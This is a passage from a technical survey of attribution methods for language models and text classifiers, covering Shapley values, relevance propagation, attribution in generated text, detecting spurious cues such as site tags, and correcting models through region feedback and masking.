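Integrated Gradients gave the same answer as Shapley values, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They say that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

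An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the parts. That is 1,024 runs for ten sentences and about $3\times10^{29}$ for 98. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting LIME's linear model with particular weights. A version that keeps $m$ of the $n$ parts gets the weight

$$\pi(m)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{m}\,m\,(n-m)},$$

which is largest for versions that keep almost everything or almost nothing. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this with their own equal weighting, theirs found more influential sentences, especially when they allowed few runs.

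*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential computation by replacing the language model with a lookup table. For each token in the context, the table stores a vector representing the text just before it. To explain a token in the response, the method finds the context tokens whose preceding text is most similar to that token's own, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. Exact Shapley values for such a vote are quick to compute. If the vote uses only one context token, computation grows in proportion to the length of the context. If it uses more, computation grows with the square of that length.

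These values are exact for the lookup table, which is not the model that wrote the response. In the vote, a context token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the response token. This makes sense for tracing a copied date or name, but a site tag that pushes a verdict towards "positive" could never get positive credit, because they are different tokens.

The results are consistent with this. On a dataset where people had marked the source passage for key words in an answer, TokenShapley chose the right passage 82 percent of the time with Llama-3, compared with 71 percent for matching hidden states directly. On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of the summary fell when the top-scoring sentences were removed. ContextCite with 64 runs did better on this measure, with a drop of 1.38 compared with 1.01 for TokenShapley, although its fitting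 procedure optimizes something very close to this measure.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with an output logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the embeddings. Suppose a linear layer computes $z_j=\sum_i W_{ji}x_i+b_j$, and unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$. The basic rule is

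$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If contributions of 2 and 1 make up $z_j=3$, and unit $j$ has a relevance of 6, it passes down 4 and 2. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain operations that this rule does not suit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers left out the blocks between the attention layers. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the whole network. A nonlinear function of a single number passes its relevance down unchanged. The softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, has the rule

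$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is an attention score, $s_i$ is the resulting weight and $R'_i$ is that weight's relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues deliberately let this rule lose some relevance. A softmax over $N$ scores outputs $1/N$ for each even when all the scores are zero, so they treat part of its output as a constant that no input caused. As a result, the token scores need not add up to the logit. Earlier rules that enforced conservation more strictly could produce numerically unstable scores.

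The method takes about as much computation as one backward run. Achtibat and colleagues report that its scores are more faithful than those from gradients, Integrated Gradients and perturbation methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. But it requires a rule for each kind of operation in the model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches these rules to the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients, which is meant to spare researchers from adapting the method to every new architecture.

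Constants matter in the small example too. It can be written as the network $1-\max(0,\,1-a-b)$. When both cues are present, the second term is 0, so the constant 1 accounts for the whole output and both cues get 0. Achtibat and colleagues mention that the constants' relevance can instead be shared equally among the inputs, which would give each cue 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related objection to relevance propagation, which is that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

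### What the scores miss when cues are redundant

We can compare the two mentions of the website with a case where the model needs both cues. If $g(a,b)=\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, either cue alone gives 0 and the two together give 1. The table shows each cue's score when both are present and how much computation each method needs for a prompt of $n$ parts.

| Method | Either cue is enough ($f$) | Both are needed ($g$) | Runs of the model | Access required |
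|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | Usually 20–300 forward and backward | Weights |
| Relevance propagation, constants kept separate | 0 | 1 | About 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights and a rule for each operation |
| Deleting one part | 0 | 1 | $n$ forward, plus the original | Output probabilities |
| Plain linear surrogate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 32 or more forward in ContextCite | Output probabilities |
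| Exact Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | $2^n$ forward | Output probabilities |

A cue can therefore score 0 under deletion or a gradient even when the model uses its information, since another part of the prompt may carry the same information. The methods that split the credit avoid this problem, but they give 0.5 in both columns, so their scores alone don't show whether removing the tag would change the output completely or not at all.

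If a cue has a high Shapley value but deleting it alone changes nothing, the prompt probably contains a substitute for it. Deleting the cues in pairs would confirm this, but a prompt of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so it is more practical to delete groups that share a meaning, such as every mention of the website. Someone who wants the model to ignore the website would also have to mark every mention, because the model can use any that remains.

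Scoring a 5,000-token prompt by deleting one token at a time takes 5,000 runs of the model, while the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. If a commercial service returns only text, deletion also requires sampling repeated answers for each version of the prompt. The method of Rauba and colleagues uses 40 answers per version, so 5,000 deletions would take about 200,000 answers.

### When the model generates text

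A classifier has one output to explain. A model that writes an answer has a new output at every token, and each token then becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until someone has specified five things:

- The score is the number to explain, such as a token's logit or its probability.
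- What is held fixed stays in the input at its real value, but the method does not vary it.
- The output can be one token, a phrase or the whole answer.
- The generation process is usually left to right. Diffusion language models instead refine a whole text over several stages, so one can also ask which stage settled the answer.
- The eligible features are the parts that can receive attribution.

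Nguyen calls these five choices an Attribution Contract. In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the task is to explain why it chose "noir". If all the preceding text is eligible for a score, the scores concentrate on "Le chien est", which the model has just written and which helps predict the next word. If those words are held fixed and only the prompt is eligible, the scores concentrate on "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows which word of the prompt mattered most.

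Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, as it answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. When all the preceding text could receive attribution, the model's own generated tokens received 29 percent of it (counting positive and negative scores alike), the question received 25 percent, and the system prompt, which holds general instructions, received 10 percent. The other 36 percent went to formatting tokens, largely to the marker at the start of the input, which tends to receive attribution even though it carries no content.

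Even so, the question may have strongly influenced the answer. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating attribution to the model's own tokens as if it measured the prompt's influence. Suppose a summary contains a made-up fact, and most of the attribution for it falls on the preceding words of the summary. The source document may still be the cause, since a misleading passage in it may have prompted those words or the made-up fact itself. A developer who overlooked this might try to fix how the model generates text when the problem was in the document.

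When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed as well. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and on average the two shared only 56 percent of their top five tokens. Even rankings based on a token's logit and on its log-probability differed, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, so an input can raise it by making the alternatives less likely.

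For the reviews, a natural score is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". A word that raises both logits equally then doesn't change the score. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this kind of difference with AttnLRP to study why models produce a wrong token rather than another one.

Nguyen's experiments also show that two ways of checking attribution scores can disagree. One tests for completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output. The other removes or reveals tokens in order of their scores and measures whether the output changes faster than with a random order.

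OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, did badly on completeness. Its router sends each token to a few of many small networks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real prompt, the router's selection changes and the output jumps, but the gradient does not capture these jumps. With 200 points on the path, the median gap was 47 percent of the change in output. It fell to 17 percent when Nguyen fixed the router's selection to the one used for the real prompt.

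Yet the scores beat random orderings for 91 percent of the generated tokens when Nguyen removed parts of the input, and for 78 percent when Nguyen revealed them. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well the scores did on these tests. Beating a random order is a fairly weak test, and the experiment covers one attribution method and short answers. In the small example, the two checks disagree the other way round. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness exactly, but deleting either of the two cues it scores at 0.5 has no effect.

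### Indirect influence and models that return only text

The scores can miss part of the prompt's influence even when the generated tokens are held fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," based on a source that mentions only the birth year. If the first sentence stays in place, deleting the source may hardly affect the second, because the model can work out the age from the first.

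Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a way to trace such influence, which also matters for models that write out their reasoning. They use an existing attribution method to score how much each generated token depends on every earlier token, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that they add up to 1. These become the entries of a matrix $A$. The total influence, direct and indirect, is

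$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and each power of $A$ covers paths with one more step. If "34" depends on "1990" with weight 0.8, and "1990" depends on the source with weight 0.9, this path adds 0.72 to the influence of the source.

Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40 percent on their measures of attribution quality. But removing the negative scores hides any text that made the output less likely. The method also assumes that influence multiplies along a path, and they describe it as an abstraction rather than a direct reading of the model's computation.

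In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train two networks for use with models that return only text. The first learns from the model's past responses to assign a number, called an energy, that is low when a prompt and response belong together and higher when they are mismatched. The second learns to select a small set of prompt sentences that fit a chosen part of the response, leaving out sentences that fit it badly. After training, the second network scores a new response in a single run, without calling the language model again.

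Requiring the omitted sentences to fit badly should discourage the network from leaving out a duplicate of an important sentence, although a penalty on selecting many sentences works against this. The larger limitation, which Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method is mostly observational and learns which sentences tend to occur with which responses. If the site tag usually appears with favourable verdicts, the method could give the tag a high score even when the language model based its verdict on the praise in the review. An optional training stage queries the language model with some prompt sentences removed, which provides some evidence from intervention. Without that stage, a high score is a reason to delete the sentence and see whether the response changes.

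## Finding cues nobody suspected

An attribution method applied to 1,000 reviews produces 1,000 sets of scores. An auditor who has never thought about site tags could read many of these sets without noticing the tag, because a dozen other words in each review may score just as high. To find an unsuspected cue, the auditor has to combine the scores into a list of candidates short enough to check.

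### Combining scores across inputs

The simplest way to find such cues is to add up each word's scores over all the inputs and rank the words by total, but this favours common words. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews. The site tag scores 0.8 in each of the 500 reviews that carry it, and "the" appears ten times in every review and scores 0.05 each time. The tag's total is 400 and the total for "the" is 500. Averaging over occurrences puts the tag ahead of "the", but it also puts a misspelling ahead of both if the misspelling appeared only once and scored 0.9.

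One can require tokens to occur a minimum number of times, or use their ranks instead of their scores. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues counted how often each token ranked among the highest in an input in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). They did this for tweets that a BERT classifier had misjudged when separating hate speech and offensive language from harmless posts. Apart from words on a list of abusive terms, the top tokens included "you", "@", "the" and several punctuation marks. Masking "you" changed the prediction for 13.6 percent of the tweets that contained it, and masking "@" did so for 10.5 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a random token.

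Errors are a good place to look because a shortcut and a relevant feature usually agree when the model is right. In the review example, a classifier that decides by the tag makes 50 errors in 1,000 reviews. Of these, 25 are negative reviews that carry the tag, so the tag should rise to the top of the list. The other 25 are positive reviews without the tag. These help less because the tag's absence causes the error, which leaves no token to receive the score.

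A total can also hide a cue that matters in only a small share of inputs. To find such cues, an auditor can cluster inputs with similar attribution maps and look at a few examples from each group. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, their work showed classifiers relying on photographers' tags. In text, the same word appears at different positions in different inputs, so an auditor would first have to make the maps comparable, for example by computing one total per vocabulary word for each input.

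### Tracing predictions to training examples

Sometimes the cue is easier to see in the training data than in the input. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example $z_t$ would change if a training example $z$ had counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z_t,z)=-\nabla L(z_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means more weight on $z$ would have lowered the loss on $z_t$. For a model with 100 million parameters, $H$ would have $10^{16}$ entries, so researchers use approximations. Pezeshkpour and colleagues considered only the last layer of BERT and also tried a simpler measure of how similar two examples are.

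An auditor with a list of influential training examples must still work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore scored the tokens inside those examples, for instance by taking the gradient of an example's influence with respect to its tokens. They call this training-feature attribution.

The researchers tested the approach on film reviews that contained a numerical rating such as "8/10". Replacing each rating with its opposite flipped 34 percent of the classifier's predictions, so the classifier did use them. Integrated Gradients, applied to the test reviews alone, ranked a number among the top five tokens in 78 percent of cases. The combined methods did so in 48 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the pair, and an auditor who didn't know about the ratings would have no obvious way to pick the best pair.

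The combined methods have a clearer advantage when the cue is a relation between words. In the HANS examples described earlier, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so highlighting words in both sentences reveals little. Ordinary training examples also contain words that the two sentences don't share, so highlighting the shared words there can show that overlap is the cue. Pezeshkpour and colleagues scored the tokens in selected training examples. The top-scoring token appeared in both sentences 72 to 81 percent of the time when they selected examples by similarity and 38 to 40 percent when they selected them by influence, compared with 17 percent for a random token.

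Researchers also found an unexpected pattern in the errors of a model that answered yes/no questions about a passage. The training examples with the most influence on those errors often had the same form as the question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". Rewording these questions as "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it did in 10 percent of cases. Asking "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but it did so in only 23 percent.

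In a user study, nine graduate students looked at misclassified film reviews and tried to name cues that the researchers had planted in the training data. They could also test their own inputs on the model. They identified 47 percent of the cues with the combined method, 32 percent with Integrated Gradients and 4 percent with influential examples alone. Most of them gave up early when they had only influential examples. With so few participants, the gap between the first two figures could easily be due to chance.

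All of this depends on having test inputs where the cue fails, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the biggest caveat to their approach. If the site tag matched the label in every available review, a classifier could rely entirely on the tag and make no errors to examine.

### Letting scores choose the edits

Testers can also use attribution to choose which words to edit. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) combines attribution with metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model gives consistent answers to related inputs. A rewording that preserves the meaning shouldn't change the prediction, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer.

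They fine-tuned DistilBERT, BART-large and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B to classify film reviews, news articles and GitHub issues (reports about software). Their procedure had four steps:

1. Take a text that the model classifies correctly and score each word by masking it.
2. Have a second language model remove or weaken the highest-scoring word. In another version, it inserts a distracting word instead.
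3. Discard the rewrite if an inference model finds that the two texts don't imply each other, or if GPT-2 finds the new text much less natural.
4. Count a verified failure if the prediction has changed.

Chen and Besenk report that an average of 3.70 percent of their rewrites produced a verified failure, 2.3 times the 1.61 percent for three simpler, rule-based methods. Most of the difference comes from having a language model do the rewriting. When that model weakened words chosen by attribution, 4.63 percent of the rewrites produced a verified failure, compared with 3.91 percent when it weakened randomly chosen words, a gain of 0.72 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 1.17). For inserted words, the gain from attribution was about 0.1 points and could have been zero.

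Deleting the top word changed DistilBERT's verdict on 17.6 percent of film reviews, but only 1.7 percent counted as failures after the checks in step 3. The checks were still lenient, requiring an implication probability of only 0.08 in each direction. One of the paper's sample rewrites turns "a fresh perspective" into "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Its listed scores would pass both checks, but a model might well be right to change its verdict on that sentence.

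Some of the failures do look like shortcuts. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic, much like the site tag in the review example. BART-large also misclassified GitHub issues when the word "bug" was missing, even if the text described an error. This is less clearly a shortcut, since a user's choice of the word "bug" is fairly good evidence of the type of issue. Chen and Besenk also report that nouns and names made up nearly half of the words behind 2,320 failures, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often the procedure chose nouns overall.

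### Planting a cue and looking for it

To learn whether attribution can find a shortcut, one needs a model whose shortcut is already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made such models by planting cues in three datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They copied some of the real examples, inserted made-up tokens at random positions, and set each label according to those tokens. The altered copies made each dataset 20 percent larger. They planted three kinds of cue:

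- With a single token, its presence gives the label.
- With a token in context, it gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

Models trained on the mixed data scored nearly 100 percent on test examples whose labels followed the planted rule, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. The first group must therefore have been using the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the planted tokens each attribution method ranked at the top. For a two-token cue, they checked the top two places.

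They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The table gives the results for SST-2, a set of short film reviews. "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector at each token, so it doesn't show whether the token raises or lowers the output.

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
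|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 95% | 50% | 51% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 100% | 76% | 92% | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 100% | 87% | 71% | 71% | 58% | 71% |
| LIME, 3,000 deletions | 100% | 84% | 85% | 98% | 88% | 77% |

The best method for BERT is the worst for the LSTM on every kind of cue. Gradient × input finds every single-token cue in the LSTM but fewer than a third of them in BERT. Performance on an easy cue is also a poor predictor of performance on a harder one. On longer film reviews, gradient × input fell from 100 percent to 35 percent in the LSTM when the cue needed a second token for context.

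Small choices within a method matter just as much. Averaging the numbers in each of BERT's gradient vectors, instead of taking the vector's length, reduced the share found to between 34 and 46 percent. The Integrated Gradients row uses a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. With padding tokens as BERT's baseline, Integrated Gradients found 79 percent of the single tokens but only 14 percent of the ordered pairs.

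These figures come from one training run per model. The planted tokens were also probably easier to find than a natural cue would be, since they were new to the vocabulary and predicted the label perfectly. In the study by Chen and Besenk, masking was the best guide for all four models, but the test favored it. They ranked the methods by deleting the words each method chose and counting changed predictions, which is nearly what masking itself measures. Its consistent lead therefore may not mean that its performance depends less on the type of model.

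The largest model in either study had about half a billion parameters. The ranking changed so much between an LSTM and BERT that gradient length, the recommended method for BERT, should be tested again on a much larger model, with a cue planted in that model, before it is used there.

### When the auditor doesn't know the cue

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person inspecting a model doesn't know what cue it relies on. They tested only image models, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class and trained models that relied on it. When they added the cue to other images, these models assigned more than 85 percent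 of them to that class, compared with fewer than 10 percent for normal models.

When the researchers knew about the tag, attribution maps usually highlighted it, but the maps also highlighted it in models that did not use it. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, and maps from normal models scored 0.73 to 0.81. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

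They also compared maps from the two kinds of model on images without the cue, to imitate an auditor who never sees it. They concluded that an auditor would not notice a problem from the maps. The maps did differ for three of the four attribution methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which they describe elsewhere as weak. But an auditor with only one model can't compare its maps with a normal model's, and so wouldn't know that they were unusual.

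In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a flawed dog classifier. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw an attribution map, influential training examples or scores for named concepts such as stripes. Among people who had not been warned about possible cues, those who saw any of these explanations gave the model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. People who saw explanations were somewhat more doubtful but did not reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

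*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be able to detect it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people noticed the cue, and a measurable difference between explanations is a weaker result than that.

### What the scores cannot determine

Some of these failures have a mathematical cause. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) sets it out for methods that satisfy both completeness, as defined earlier for Integrated Gradients, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

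A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. By completeness, the score must equal $f(1)-f(0)$. If $f(x)=x$, the score is 1. If $f$ rises from 0 to 1 by $x=0.5$ and then stays flat, the score is still 1, even though small changes around the real input have no effect. If $f$ falls and then rises back to its starting value at $x=1$, the score is 0, even though the output is rising at the real input.

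Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any two kinds of behaviour near the input. There are always two models that behave in those two ways and give the feature the same score. As a result, any rule that uses only the scores to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature must satisfy

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting that a model responds to the feature, and specificity is the chance of correctly concluding that a model doesn't. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

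The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes being considered. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

The result leaves several possibilities open:

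- It concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce the models that cause trouble. In experiments with small networks, however, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing on almost all of five tabular and three image datasets.
- Gradients do reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes, and most methods work on linear models. In the experiments, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images.
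- The theorem is about scores for a single input, so it doesn't settle what an auditor could learn from thousands of inputs together.
- A token that is either present or absent has only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete features only if these have more than a few values.

Even when each cue is either present or absent, Shapley values can fail to show whether deleting one would matter, as in the earlier example with two mentions of the website.

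*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can use such features differently. Two models trained on the same reviews might rely on different cues, one on the tag and the other on the footer, so a faithful ranking would change from one training run to the next.

### Scores for suspects, edits for evidence

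A reasonable response is to use attribution only to suggest cues, then test each one by editing the input. Pezeshkpour and colleagues end their procedure with such tests. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough direct queries to a model can establish whether it relies on a feature, which can't be determined from attribution scores. In one of their examples, which assumes that the output changes no faster than the feature, about 20,000 queries are enough to test ten features with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms.

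Scores are still useful because they reduce the number of tests. Checking 20 candidate words on 200 pairs of texts each takes 8,000 runs of the model, while checking a vocabulary of 50,000 words this way would take 20 million. If a method gives the tag a high score in a model that ignores it, the only harm is 400 wasted runs. Some words will reach the top of a long list by chance, so it makes sense to find the candidates in one part of the data and test them in another. The best method depends on the model and the cue, so combining the top candidates from several methods is safer than trusting one.

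Edits can show that a model doesn't rely on a suspected cue, but they can't reveal a cue that isn't on the list. A cue may be missing because it is spread over the whole text, like the blurred backgrounds, because several words carry the same information and none scores highly alone, or because it doesn't appear in the texts the auditor examined. Searching sparse features, or training several models that must use different rules, may suggest other candidates. The person reading the list may still overlook a cue at the top if they see nothing wrong with it, as might happen with the word "bug" in a list of software issues.

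## Collecting feedback on input regions and turning it into training data

Once an edit has confirmed that a classifier relies on the site tag, one way to correct the classifier is region feedback, in which people mark the parts of an input that should or should not affect its decision. A program can then turn these marks into new training examples.

### The loop and its three cases

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed explanatory interactive learning, a training loop in which people correct a model's explanations as well as its answers. It extends active learning, where a model repeatedly picks an unlabelled input, usually one it is unsure about, and a person supplies the label. Their algorithm, CAIPI (caipirinhas are made with limes, and the algorithm uses LIME), works as follows:

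1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples available.
2. Pick an unlabelled input.
3. Predict its label, and use LIME to find the parts that contributed most to the prediction.
4. Show the input, the prediction and the highlighted parts to a person, and collect a correction.
5. For each part the person marks as irrelevant, make a fixed number of copies of the input that vary this part and keep everything else, including the label.
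6. Add the input and its copies to the training set, retrain the classifier, and start again from step 2.

The correction in step 4 depends on which of three cases applies:

- Right for the right reasons: the prediction and the explanation are both correct, so the person does nothing.
- Wrong for the wrong reasons: the prediction is wrong, and the person gives the correct label.
- Right for the wrong reasons: the prediction is correct, but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts. The person marks them.

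Active learning could not deal with predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. For example, confirming the label of a tagged positive review only adds another review in which the tag matches the label.

CAIPI does not collect marks when the prediction is wrong. This seems wasteful, since a negative review that the classifier labels positive because of its tag is the clearest sign of the shortcut. The method would also let a person mark the tag in these cases.

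Teso and Kersting explain why the copies should work by considering a linear classifier that separates the classes with a margin. With weights $w$ and an offset $b$, every training example $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ must satisfy $y(w\cdot x+b)\ge 1$. If two copies $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ of the same input both lie exactly on the margin, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$w\cdot(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)=0.$$

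If the copies lie exactly on the margin and the marked part is a single feature, that feature's weight must be zero, because the copies differ only in that part. But if the tag pushes a positive review further towards "positive", the untagged copy can lie on the margin while the tagged one lies beyond it, and the tag can keep a positive weight.

### What the copies do to the tag

The same problem appears in the review example, where 475 of the 500 positive reviews and 25 of the 500 negative ones carry the tag. Suppose a person marks the tag in every tagged positive review, and the system adds one untagged copy of each. The table compares this with adding a copy of all 1,000 reviews, with the tag removed from those that have it and added to those that don't. The last column is for the best possible classifier based on the tag and the word "excellent".

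| Training data | Share positive among tagged reviews | Share positive among untagged reviews | Accuracy where the tag is unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| With untagged copies of the tagged positive reviews | 95% | 51% | 65% |
| With a switched copy of every review | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The classifier learns from the untagged positive copies to judge untagged reviews by the word. It still calls every tagged review positive because the copies include no negative reviews with the tag. Correcting this requires adding the tag to negative reviews.

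Marks alone will not produce those reviews, because a missing tag gets no attribution score, so there is nothing to mark. People may also struggle to see how a missing word can matter. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of 15 studies, mentions an early experiment in which some users did not understand why the absence of certain words made a classifier more certain. It is therefore better to treat a mark as information about the cue, and switch the cue in both classes, than to switch it only in the inputs where someone marked it.

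The value that replaces the cue also matters. Teso and Kersting allow a random value, a chosen alternative, or the value from another example of the same class. Using a value from the same class would hardly help here, because 95 percent of positive reviews carry the tag.

### Early tests

To test the copies, Teso and Kersting used 70,000 small pictures of clothing and added a square to a corner of each. The shade of the square depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on these pictures classified 48 percent of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the square in a random shade, raised accuracy to 82 percent. Adding three or five copies raised it to 85 percent, as did a penalty on the network's gradients (covered in the next section). The researchers knew where the squares were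 and varied them in every training picture without anyone marking them, so the results show what complete and correct feedback can achieve.

Feedback can also guide a model towards one rule when the labels fit more than one. In another test, two rules about the colours in a small grid gave the same label for every image. Simulated corrections pushed a linear classifier towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on a similar classifier whose training did not favour using few features.

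The text experiment is less convincing. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and a program simulated the person's feedback. It treated about a fifth of the words as relevant and marked any other word that LIME highlighted. With these corrections, the classifier's explanations matched the relevant words better. But the researchers had chosen the relevant words by automatic feature selection, which can keep a word just because it predicts the label, as the site tag does.

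Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the loop to a real scientific problem, recognising diseased sugar beet leaves. They cut discs from healthy leaves and leaves they had infected with a fungus, and photographed the discs on a nutrient gel. A neural network reached 99 percent accuracy on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, but heat maps suggested that it recognised the infected leaves by the gel. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification and supplied masks that separated it from the leaf. The researchers then retrained the network with a gradient penalty instead of CAIPI's copies.

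Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95 percent. The researchers had no test images without the misleading background, so they made some by painting over it. When they used the average colour of the background, the original network scored 81 percent and the corrected one 87. When they used the average colour of the whole image, the scores were 50 and 82 percent. The correction helped in both cases, but the measured benefit depended heavily on the colour used. The correction worked less well on ordinary colour images, where the researchers could not get the network to ignore the background completely.

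A second experiment in the paper closely resembles the review example. In a set of photographs of five kinds of object, only the pictures of horses carried a source tag. Feedback on the tag's location moved the heat map away from it, and accuracy fell from 78 to 73 percent. Some loss is expected when the test pictures of horses also carry the tag, because the network has stopped using a cue that helps classify them.

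### Deleting or masking the cue

A simpler option is to remove the marked words from the training data. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a 2016 experiment in which crowd workers looked at LIME explanations for ten newsgroup posts and picked out words that should not matter. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds.

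Training on copies of an example with and without the tag gives the classifier direct evidence that the tag doesn't matter. Deleting the tag teaches it less. If the tag never appears in training, the classifier learns nothing about it, and a pretrained language model may keep any association it already had. Deletion is therefore safer if the system also removes the tag from new inputs.

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) tests masking, which replaces a word with a placeholder. The task was to predict from clinical notes whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 hospital stays, 438 of which ended the day after surgery. The notes sometimes contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", which reveal a decision staff have already made.

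The researchers first trained BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on clinical text. They then used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to score the tokens in the training notes. They flagged tokens that had high average scores and appeared on a list of discharge-related words, such as "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". They masked these tokens in the notes and trained the model again with the same settings.

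| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, the chance that a patient who went home the next day gets a higher probability than one who stayed | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision, the share of predicted next-day discharges that were correct | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall, the share of next-day discharges that the model found | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

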